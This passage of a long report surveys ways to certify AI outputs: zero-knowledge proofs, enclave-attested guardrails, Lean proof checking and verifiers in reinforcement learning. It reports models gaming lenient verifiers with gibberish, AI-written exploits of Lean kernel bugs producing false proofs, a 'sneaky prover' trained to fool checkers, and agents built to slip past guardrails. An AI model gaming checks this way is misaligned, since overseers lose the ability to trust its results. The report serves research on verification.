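Model size is a more serious limit. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that existing systems stop at about 13 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion. Existing proofs also cover a copy of the model with its numbers converted to a simpler format, because the cryptography cannot easily handle the rounding that GPUs do. Wang found that the tables and rounding in NanoZK made almost no difference to how well the models predicted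 text, so the conversion matters little for ordinary answers.

Even a perfect proof of computation shows only that the model produced the answer. If a model left out the tax allowance and answered 12,000 instead of 10,000, no formal proof could show that 12,000 was correct, but a zero-knowledge proof that the model answered 12,000 would still pass.

### Proofs about training

Proving how a company trained a model is even harder, because training repeats a more complicated computation a vast number of times. Liang and colleagues note that one earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network.

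One method proves how well a trained model performs on a test, but not how it was trained. An auditor chooses the test, such as how well the model predicts a certain kind of text. The company that trained the model commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the test material, so it cannot adjust the model to fit. The company then proves the model's score. The proof does not show what data or how much computing power went into training, so a company could still prove an excellent score for a model trained on stolen books.

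Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to check the training run itself. The company would publish fingerprints of its data, starting weights and intermediate results, while auditors' devices recorded the traffic between its machines. The auditors would then pick steps at random for the company to prove. The researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. Nobody has built the system yet, and they estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months.

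### Secure hardware and proof-of-guardrail

Secure hardware offers a much cheaper certificate to anyone willing to trust its maker. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter, and then sign a statement of exactly which program ran. This is called remote attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use it to prove that an AI agent's replies passed through a guardrail, a program that screens for unsafe or false content. Without such evidence, users have only the developer's word. The proof works as follows:

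1. The developer loads the guardrail into an enclave, inside a public program that handles all the agent's messages. The hardware records a hash of this code, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The developer adds the private agent, whose instructions stay hidden from users.
3. When the agent replies, the hardware signs a document containing the hash of the code and a hash of the user's message and the reply.
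4. The user recomputes both hashes from the public code and the conversation, and checks the signature against the cloud provider's public key.

Jin and colleagues tested this with an agent on Amazon's cloud. They altered the guardrail, the signed document or the reply, and the checks detected every change. Running inside the enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25 to 38% slower. Signing took about 100 milliseconds and checking took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but only about 19 cents an hour.

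The signed attestation shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail can be wrong. Of the two tested, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content. The other, a fact-checker called Loki, was wrong about 26% of the items it passed as factual and failed to recognise 39% of the items that were factual. An agent that withheld whatever Loki flagged would therefore suppress many true statements, and each refusal would have a valid attestation.

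A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and design an agent whose harmful replies get past it. In the tests, the agent's underlying model ran on an outside company's servers, so the enclave could establish which service the program called but not which model that service used. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

A chatbot user may reasonably trust Amazon, but that would be a lot to ask of rival governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers security features in AI chips as one way to check treaty compliance. It finds unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust.

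### True claims that these methods leave uncertified

Citations cannot certify an original inference. Suppose an AI system reads one paper showing that a drug blocks a certain enzyme and another linking that enzyme to a disease, and correctly infers that the drug will help. Citations can support both premises, but not the conclusion if nobody has published it. A strict judge of support would mark this conclusion down along with the overstated ones that Singha Roy and colleagues found. People often want research systems to make this kind of inference, so requiring a supporting citation for every sentence would exclude some of the systems' most useful work.

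Unpublished observations are hard to cite, as is much of the practical knowledge that experts never write down. Claims of absence are also hard to cite. If no trial has tested a treatment, there may be no source to cite for that, and the best available evidence is a record of a thorough search.

Proofs of computation do not certify claims about the world, and many true claims about computation also go uncertified. A company may run the large model it advertises and still be unable to prove it, because the model is too big for current zero-knowledge systems and the company's servers do not support attestation. Almost no honest company could supply such a proof today, so customers should not count the lack of one against this company.

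A certificate can also fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* gives an example in which a table correctly lists 2² = 4, 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1. Each row of the certificate must point to another row, even the last row, whose pointer is never used. If that pointer contains a zero, the checker rejects the whole table.

For a forecast such as the 7% for respiratory infections, citations could support the individual facts, and a proof of computation could show that a particular model produced the figure. A proof of the model's track record would be more useful. A developer could commit to a forecasting model's weights, wait for new events, and then let an auditor choose which events to test the model on, using questions and background material from before the outcomes were known. A proof of the model's score, like the one Liang and colleagues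 describe, would let readers rely on that record without trusting the developer.

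## Cases where a certificate passed and the claim was not established

Like a citation, a formal proof can pass its check and leave the claim unproved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how on his blog, Xena, after OpenAI released its 722 papers. He recommends four questions for anyone who hears that a theorem was "checked in Lean", particularly if an AI system wrote the code:

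1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as mathematicians state it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, with no gaps or extra assumptions?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Checking whether code compiles is easy with enough hardware. In September 2026 Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling its 13 million lines of code. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

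Gaps and extra assumptions are also easy to find. A Lean author can mark an unfinished step with "sorry", or declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference warns that Lean's editor shows blue ticks beside a theorem even if it depends on an earlier result with such a gap. But a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any gap appears in that list. Lean has three standard axioms, and any others need a justification. Rute (2025), in a forum for Lean users, judged that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

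### A wrong or weaker statement

Comparing a Lean statement with the intended theorem takes human judgement, and small slips are easy to miss. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers a, b and c. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile. The slip would do little harm to someone who asked for a proof, since no proof could pass. But an AI system asked to prove or disprove the statement could return a valid Lean disproof, which would not refute Fermat's Last Theorem itself.

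Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, because a proof passes and nothing looks wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about the shortest period of a repeating sequence. The Lean version required that no smaller number be a period, but 0 trivially counted as a period, so no sequence could meet the conditions. A theorem about things that cannot exist is automatically true, so an AI system could prove this one without doing any of the intended mathematics.

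Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five collections used to test AI provers. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced mechanical evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample or a proof that the conditions contradict each other. Many of the problems appear in several versions, so these figures do not give an error rate.

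In OpenAI's release, the Lean code sometimes proves less than the paper does. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong roughly one time in eight.

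In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated much of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the results. Meta's paper reported that 56% of one book's target statements had been formalised, but one of them, Jack McCarthy, could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

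Even an expert may struggle to check a long statement. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The meaning of the Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the crucial ones carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove. But a proof would not reveal a mistake that makes a theorem easier, because it could still pass.

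#### Fixing the statement in advance

A verifier can prevent some of these problems by writing the Lean statement before the prover starts work. A tool called comparator, described in Reservoir's *Comparator*, then checks the prover's answer. It works as follows:

1. The verifier writes a challenge file with the theorem's statement and no proof, and lists the permitted axioms.
2. The prover sends a solution file that repeats the statement and adds a proof.
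3. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, so that the prover's code cannot tamper with the rest of the machine.
4. It confirms that the two statements match, including every definition they rely on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It replays the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the verifier wishes, through nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust.

This stops a prover from quietly changing the question, but the verifier can still ask the wrong question. Suppose the challenge leaves a blank and asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if the statement in the blank is true. The verifier expects the answer "true" or "false", but a prover could fill in the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof would pass without showing whether the hypothesis is true. Reservoir therefore recommends that a person or some other verifier look at every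 answer that fills in a blank.

Strict comparison can also cause false rejections. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Lean users discussing a similar tool, SafeVerify, said it might reject correct proofs because of trivial differences in syntax or files.

Verifiers can also search for faulty definitions by trying to exploit them. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a result in geometry whose Lean proof initially assumed several published results. The mathematicians had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger theorem than they thought possible, or to refute one of the published results. The agent failed to prove the stronger theorem but found that two of the publications contained false claims. The mathematicians then replaced the assumed results one by one with Lean proofs. A failed attack is decent evidence for the definitions,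 though it does not certify them. A capable agent with a clear target would probably have found an easy contradiction.

### A different argument

A Lean proof can establish the right theorem without confirming the written proof that came with it. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the cubic p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises the cubic as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)², which is never negative for x ≥ −1 because neither factor is negative there.

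When asked to write the faulty argument in Lean, the model returned a proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only the tick beside the theorem might conclude that the original argument was sound.

Silent repairs are a particular problem in teaching. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates university students' proofs into Lean to give them feedback. They warn that a silent repair would make it harder for students to see whether the system had understood and verified their own reasoning. Their system therefore shows students, in ordinary language, how it interpreted each step.

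Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written argument and the Lean code in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Its repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains Lean proofs that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and smooth outside forces for which no smooth solution lasts for ever. (In unbounded space, the result excludes only solutions whose kinetic energy stays bounded.)

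One mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper, about an operation that reverses a kind of differentiation. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the operation's output in terms of the derivatives of its input. Its proof splits the input into waves. Bounding one more derivative of the input guarantees that high-frequency waves are smaller by another factor of their frequency. Each derivative of the output uses up one of these factors, and so does the operation itself. The remaining factors must make the waves small enough to have a finite sum.

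| | OpenAI's paper | The Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of the input required | m + 4 | m + 5 |
| Factors used by derivatives of the output | m | m |
| Factors used by the operation | 1 | 1 |
| Factors left to make the sum finite | 3 | 4 |

In two dimensions, three factors are enough, so the paper's argument needs only four extra derivatives. The Lean code relies on a cruder intermediate result that needs four factors and therefore five extra derivatives. Its estimate is weaker because it requires more of the input, but the functions involved are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order, so this need not cause difficulty later in the proof. Bastounis and colleagues also examined a bound involving pressure, for which the Lean code uses a different method and reaches a different formula.

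Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the Navier-Stokes theorem, and they do not claim that the paper's written proof is wrong. They dispute only that the Lean proof shows the written one to be correct. OpenAI describes the code as formalising the "results" in its paper, and a different proof of the same theorem arguably fits that description. But the estimate with four derivatives is itself a mathematical claim, and the Lean estimate does not certify it. A mathematician who wants to reuse it should check the written proof, as with any other paper.

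How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. An engineer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true loses nothing if the written proof is flawed, but a mathematician who hopes to learn a method from that proof could lose months.

#### Checking the written argument

Researchers are developing ways to certify the argument as well as the result. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) proposes dividing a written proof into segments and formalising each one, instead of letting software search for any proof of the theorem. *FaithSieve* has a language model compare each Lean statement with the step it represents. The model scores several criteria separately, including whether the two concern the same objects, whether each implication runs in the right direction, and whether assumptions and conclusions keep their roles. A step counts as faithful only if the total and every critical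 score exceed a threshold.

These scores are a model's judgements, so they are much weaker evidence than a kernel check. But they could help a person quickly find where to look. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the relevant passages, it took just over three minutes to identify each of the two Navier-Stokes mismatches.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. A text might refer to "the smallest n for which this equation has no solution" when there is no such n. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a translation could compile even though the number doesn't exist. Deciding in general whether such an n exists is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. Like the theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan, this is a limit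 on the worst case. A translator allowed to answer "don't know" could still handle most ordinary papers faithfully.

### A faulty checker

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps, used no extra axioms and passed Lean's kernel.

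Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions. In an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura says Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the release containing the fix. Lean's ordinary input system would have caught the error, so only code that bypassed it could exploit the bug, and an honest author was very unlikely to trigger it by accident.

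The "disproof" also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had only just fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, concluded that rechecking with an independent kernel had not been enough. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs. Both are right about the facts, but de Moura's point is more useful, since anyone with up-to-date versions of the two kernels would have been safe.

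AI systems found or exploited several other kernel bugs that summer, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026):

| Date of the fix | Role of AI | Would other checks have caught a false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | GPT-5.6 Sol helped Patrick Hulin find the bug. | Yes. The bug did not affect comparator. |
| 28 July | AI helped Kumar produce the Collatz "disproof". | Comparator with only Lean's kernel would not. An up-to-date nanoda would. |
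| 21 August | OpenAI's internal models found a bug in how the kernel remembered earlier comparisons. | Yes. Nanoda caught both exploits. |
| 21 August | OpenAI's internal models wrote an exploit for a bug in how the kernel recognised propositions. | Nanoda accepted a false proof. Lean's developers believe another kernel, lean4lean, would not have. |

People have also used Claude to find bugs in the kernel of Rocq, so the problem is not peculiar to Lean.

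The software around a kernel can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue ticks beside a few lines of nonsense. The security company found a fault in a low-level text-handling function while using GPT-5.6 to review code. An earlier fault affected results that a developer had published in earnest. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that a Lean search command could indicate success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this fault.

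#### Using several checkers

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a single command in Lean 4.36.0 that rechecks a whole project with Lean's official kernel, a stricter replay through the same kernel, and the four additional kernels that now ship with Lean. If two kernels each accepted one false proof in a thousand and their failures were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. Real kernels' failures are less independent. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developers had carried over part of the official kernel's design. An attacker can also combine unrelated bugs, as the Collatz proof did.

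Certificates have an advantage here over a trusted person's word because anyone can recheck them. Brossard advises organisations that rely on Lean for security to recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. Rechecking requires the old code to keep working. When Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI agents, rechecked 26 of its Lean files in November, two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Their theorems were still true and small repairs fixed both files, but a strict verifier would have rejected them before the repairs.

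The Lean Language Reference lists some assumptions, such as a secure sandbox and a sound logic, that remain even with comparator and several kernels. The logic is probably the least worrying of these. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a version of the logic can be translated into ordinary set theory with a few extra axioms about very large sets.

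### How much to doubt a certified claim

For most certified claims, there is more reason to suspect the statement than the kernel. Every kernel accepted all 26 of Artificial Wasteland's files, but the site's AI agents found and corrected 13 places where a page claimed more than its file proved. Many kernel exploits, by contrast, came from people looking for bugs. The kernel could become a greater concern if developers reward AI systems for passing a checker, and de Moura expects more exploits because AI is "really good" at finding them.

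A mismatch usually casts doubt on what the certificate covers, and much less often on whether the theorem is true. Suppose a reader knows that 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems lack a certificate for their main result, but not which ones. If the other 252 are in order, and an uncertified result has a 0.69 probability of being true, as in the earlier example, then the reader should give any one of the 290 a probability of about 0.96. Reading the Lean statement would then raise this to nearly 1 if it matches the main result, or lower it to about 0.69 if it doesn't. The 0.69 should perhaps be higher, because the code often proves an important part of the paper.

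A surprising claim needs more checking than an expected one, even if both have certificates. Suppose a true claim gets a certificate one time in ten, and a false one gets a certificate, through some undetected fault, one time in a thousand. A certificate then raises the probability of a claim from 80% to 99.8%. If the claim started at 1%, which might be too high for a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the same certificate raises it only to about 50%. A verifier should then compare the certified statement with the intended one and check the proof with current versions of several kernels before deciding whether to believe the claim.

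## Training experiments that reward only checkable answers

A verifier's mistakes matter more during training than afterwards, because developers use its verdicts to change the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a verifier gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the verifier rejects a correct answer, the model becomes less likely to give it again. Overseers may then never see that answer and so can't notice it is missing.

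### The prover-verifier game

The best-known attempt to train a model to give checkable answers comes from OpenAI. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems with known answers. They adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021, with three players:

- The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier.
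- The sneaky prover tries to write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
- The verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely each solution is to be correct, without seeing the answer key.

The two provers are one model with different instructions. In the main runs, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The verifier stands in for a human overseeing a more capable system.

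Training proceeds in rounds, each with two steps:

1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. The solutions come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, so the verifier studies the tricks that fooled its predecessors.
2. The prover also starts afresh and practises both roles against the new verifier. The round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.

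The prover's reward depends on the answer key and on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. The table gives the rewards for a solution 0.8 above that average and for one 0.3 below it.

| | 0.8 above average | 0.3 below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover, correct solution | +0.8 | −1 |
| Helpful prover, incorrect solution | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky prover, correct solution | −0.8 | −1 |
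| Sneaky prover, incorrect solution | +0.8 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average therefore earns the same −1 as an incorrect one. This false rejection is deliberate and is meant to push the prover towards solutions that a weak verifier can follow. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule under which the helpful prover always earned more for a correct solution than for an incorrect one, but training went worse. They suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

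For comparison, the researchers trained a prover for correctness alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on. They became faster and more accurate over the rounds of the game when judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they were as good at judging its solutions as they had been at judging the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

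Nobody had trained the helpful prover on human judgements, but as its solutions became easier for a small model to check, they also became easier for people to check. The 45-second limit makes this weaker evidence about experts with more time, who might have managed with the longer solutions. The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which became smaller, such as one sentence wrongly turned into an equation. That result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests that a convincing style can make false claims more believable as well as true ones.

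The method worked only for some gaps in ability between prover and verifier. With a verifier ten times smaller than in the main runs, training became unstable and produced weak provers. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Poorly chosen settings may explain some of these results. If they do not, the method may be least useful for systems that are far more capable than their overseers.

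### The legibility tax

Training the helpful prover to be easier to check reduced its accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained for correctness alone, a difference of about 20 correct answers per 100 problems. A count of false rejections would not include these missing answers, because the helpful prover never gives them.

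One likely cause is that the prover uses the same text to work out its answer and to justify it. A student who had to solve every problem in sentences a ten-year-old could follow would probably solve fewer. Kirchner and colleagues therefore thought their figures might exaggerate the tax, and suggested letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A translator receives the solver's solution and learns to rewrite it so that the verifier can check it, while keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator, which is told the right answer, argues for a wrong one. The results on 1,024 test problems were:

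| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so the combined system had almost no tax. But the prover in the ordinary game had to write a proof without first working on the problem, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been a main cause of the tax. If so, letting the prover work privately before writing the proof might have recovered much of the lost accuracy without a translator.

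The experiment also used small models: the solver and translator were versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in 2023, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, though they observed that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and better structured. The 56.9% counts every correct answer, whether or not the verifier accepts it, so a translator could preserve all the solver's correct answers and still have some rejected.

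Separating the translator from the solver may also avoid a risk raised by Kirchner and colleagues, who warn that rewarding a model for how its working looks could teach it to hide its intentions. The translator leaves the solver's working alone. However, the translated proof may not reflect how the solver reached its answer, much as a Lean proof can establish a theorem by a different argument from the written one.

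Also, a translator can help only if a short justification exists. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but cannot explain in words that would convince others. Forecasts have the same problem.

### Automatic verifiers that reject correct answers

Most open reasoning models learn by a simpler method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An automatic verifier compares the model's final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. A verifier made of hand-written rules recognises only the forms its rules cover, so it can give 0 to a correct answer that developers want to reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which such a verifier failed to match −4in with −4ni.

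Rule-based verifiers often reject correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that widely used rule-based verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers on average across four collections of mathematics problems, and 22% on a harder collection. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based verifiers rejected 42 to 65% of correct answers on general science questions.

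Using a model as the verifier doesn't always help. The survey includes these error rates, the first two of which come from the same mathematics benchmark:

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 10.4% | 0% |
| A language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| A model trained to score mathematical solutions | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Measuring false rejections usually requires somebody to decide which answers are correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) avoids this by rewriting the answer key in ways that cannot change its meaning, so any rejection is a mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common verifiers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewrites. Researchers rarely publish the configuration they used, so it is hard to know how many correct answers a given training run rejected.

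False rejections become more common as models improve. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to write. In another study in the survey, a model judging answers without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An overseer would therefore lose the largest share of correct answers on the problems where help is most valuable.

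#### How often a rejected answer is correct

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied the same mistakes by having two language models re-examine 226,000 answers that a rule-based verifier had marked wrong. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that the models had misjudged one. The most common causes of false rejection were words in an answer, formatting and notation.

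The 38.5% and 14% figures are compatible because the first is a share of the rejected answers and the second is a share of the correct ones. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the verifier rejects 14% of its correct answers and all of its incorrect ones. The verifier then rejects 112 correct answers and 200 incorrect ones, so by Bayes' rule a rejected answer has a 36% probability of being correct. A training algorithm that gives every rejected answer a reward of 0 treats that probability as zero.

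### What a false rejection does to training

A common training algorithm called GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Suppose four of the model's eight answers are correct, but the verifier rejects two of those four. The average reward is then 0.25, when it should be 0.5.

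| Answers | Result with a perfect verifier | Result with two false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers that the verifier accepts | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Two correct answers that the verifier rejects | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Four incorrect answers | −0.50 | −0.25 |

Each rejected correct answer gets −0.25 when it should get +0.5, so training discourages it as much as an incorrect answer. Training also discourages incorrect answers less than it should and pushes the model too hard towards the two correct answers that passed. GRPO usually then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives the rejected correct answers −0.58 when they should get +1.

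Training can still work, because correct answers score higher on average than incorrect ones. The four correct answers average +0.25 and the incorrect ones −0.25, a gap of 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. In general, the gap before dividing by the standard deviation is J = 1 − (false rejection rate) − (false acceptance rate), which here is 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed what happens when these errors are random. If J is positive, the model should improve more slowly than it would with a perfect verifier but eventually become as accurate. If J is zero, it should learn nothing, and if J is negative, it should get worse. In their experiments, a small model learning to write Python programs improved or deteriorated as the theory predicts.

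Training runs have limited time, so slower learning can mean a less accurate model. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment by Rad and colleagues with J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 when there were no errors.

If the verifier rejects all four correct answers in the example, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Xu and colleagues found that this happens often early in training. Their rule-based verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, but language models that rechecked the answers found none for 35%. So on about 15% of questions, the model gave a correct answer but learned nothing from it. These are likely to be hard questions, because the model usually gives few correct answers to those, so the verifier is more likely to reject them all.

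#### Errors that follow a pattern

Verifiers' errors usually follow a pattern, and a model can learn it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, using verifiers designed to make specific errors. One verifier rejected any correct answer that used a common piece of mathematical formatting. The model stopped using the formatting and eventually became about as accurate as one trained with a perfect verifier. Another verifier rejected correct answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese, according to Gupta and Joshi.

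A model can therefore get around a false rejection if it can express the same answer in a form the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stopped improving when the verifier rejected correct answers across a whole domain. That case is closer to claims that cannot be certified, because rewriting a forecast does not make it checkable. Rewarding only checkable answers gives the model no reason to make such claims, however good they are.

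False acceptances can do more damage than false rejections because a model can learn to cause them. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 0.6% of its answers were correct by the end, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier. This is a strong argument for using strict verifiers in training, even though they reject some correct answers.

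### Reducing false rejections without rewarding nonsense

The most direct remedy is to give rejected answers a second check. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that checks only the answers the rules reject. Adding it increased training time by 6% and raised average scores on four mathematics benchmarks by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points from a similar combination of rules and a verifier model, with 25.7% more training time. The gap did not close when they trained for longer, so in practice false rejections did more than delay learning.

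A second check matters more when answers are complicated. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with three verifiers and two sets of problems. One set had mostly simple answers, while the other had only complicated ones, such as matrices and sets of equations. The table gives average scores across several benchmarks. Before training, the model scored 13.3.

| Verifier | Trained on simple answers | Trained on complicated answers |
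|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small model specialised in checking answers | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| Large general-purpose model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier made little difference when answers were simple, but when they were complicated, training with the large verifier produced almost twice the score of training with the hand-written rules. Training with the specialised verifier left the model worse than before, although that verifier agreed with human judgements 82.7% of the time on a deliberately difficult test. This may be because it accepted wrong answers during training. When Huang and colleagues tested the same verifier with wrong answers disguised in simple ways, such as with a confident explanation, some of these tricks worked more than a quarter of the time.

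Huang and colleagues also saw a model learn such tricks during training. They had trained a verifier to recognise more correct answers, and it did so on a fixed test. But when they used it to train a model, the model's rewards jumped after about 450 steps while its real accuracy fell. The model had learned to submit a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning first resisted these tricks throughout training.

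Developers can also leave the verifier unchanged and correct for its errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which a small model rechecks about a tenth of the rejected answers to estimate the false rejection rate, which the training algorithm uses to adjust its updates. With real verifiers, the method improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points. It assumes that the verifier is equally likely to reject any correct answer, which is false if correct answers to hard questions are rejected more often. In another study, the correction failed when the errors in the answer keys matched the model's own mistakes.

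Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which appear in 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi count. These models can improve for reasons unrelated to the verifier. In one study, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while other families gained little or got worse. A gain of two or three points from a better verifier may therefore not carry over to other models. The measured false rejection rates are more reliable because they do not depend on how a model responds to training.

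### Whether training carries over to tasks that are harder to check

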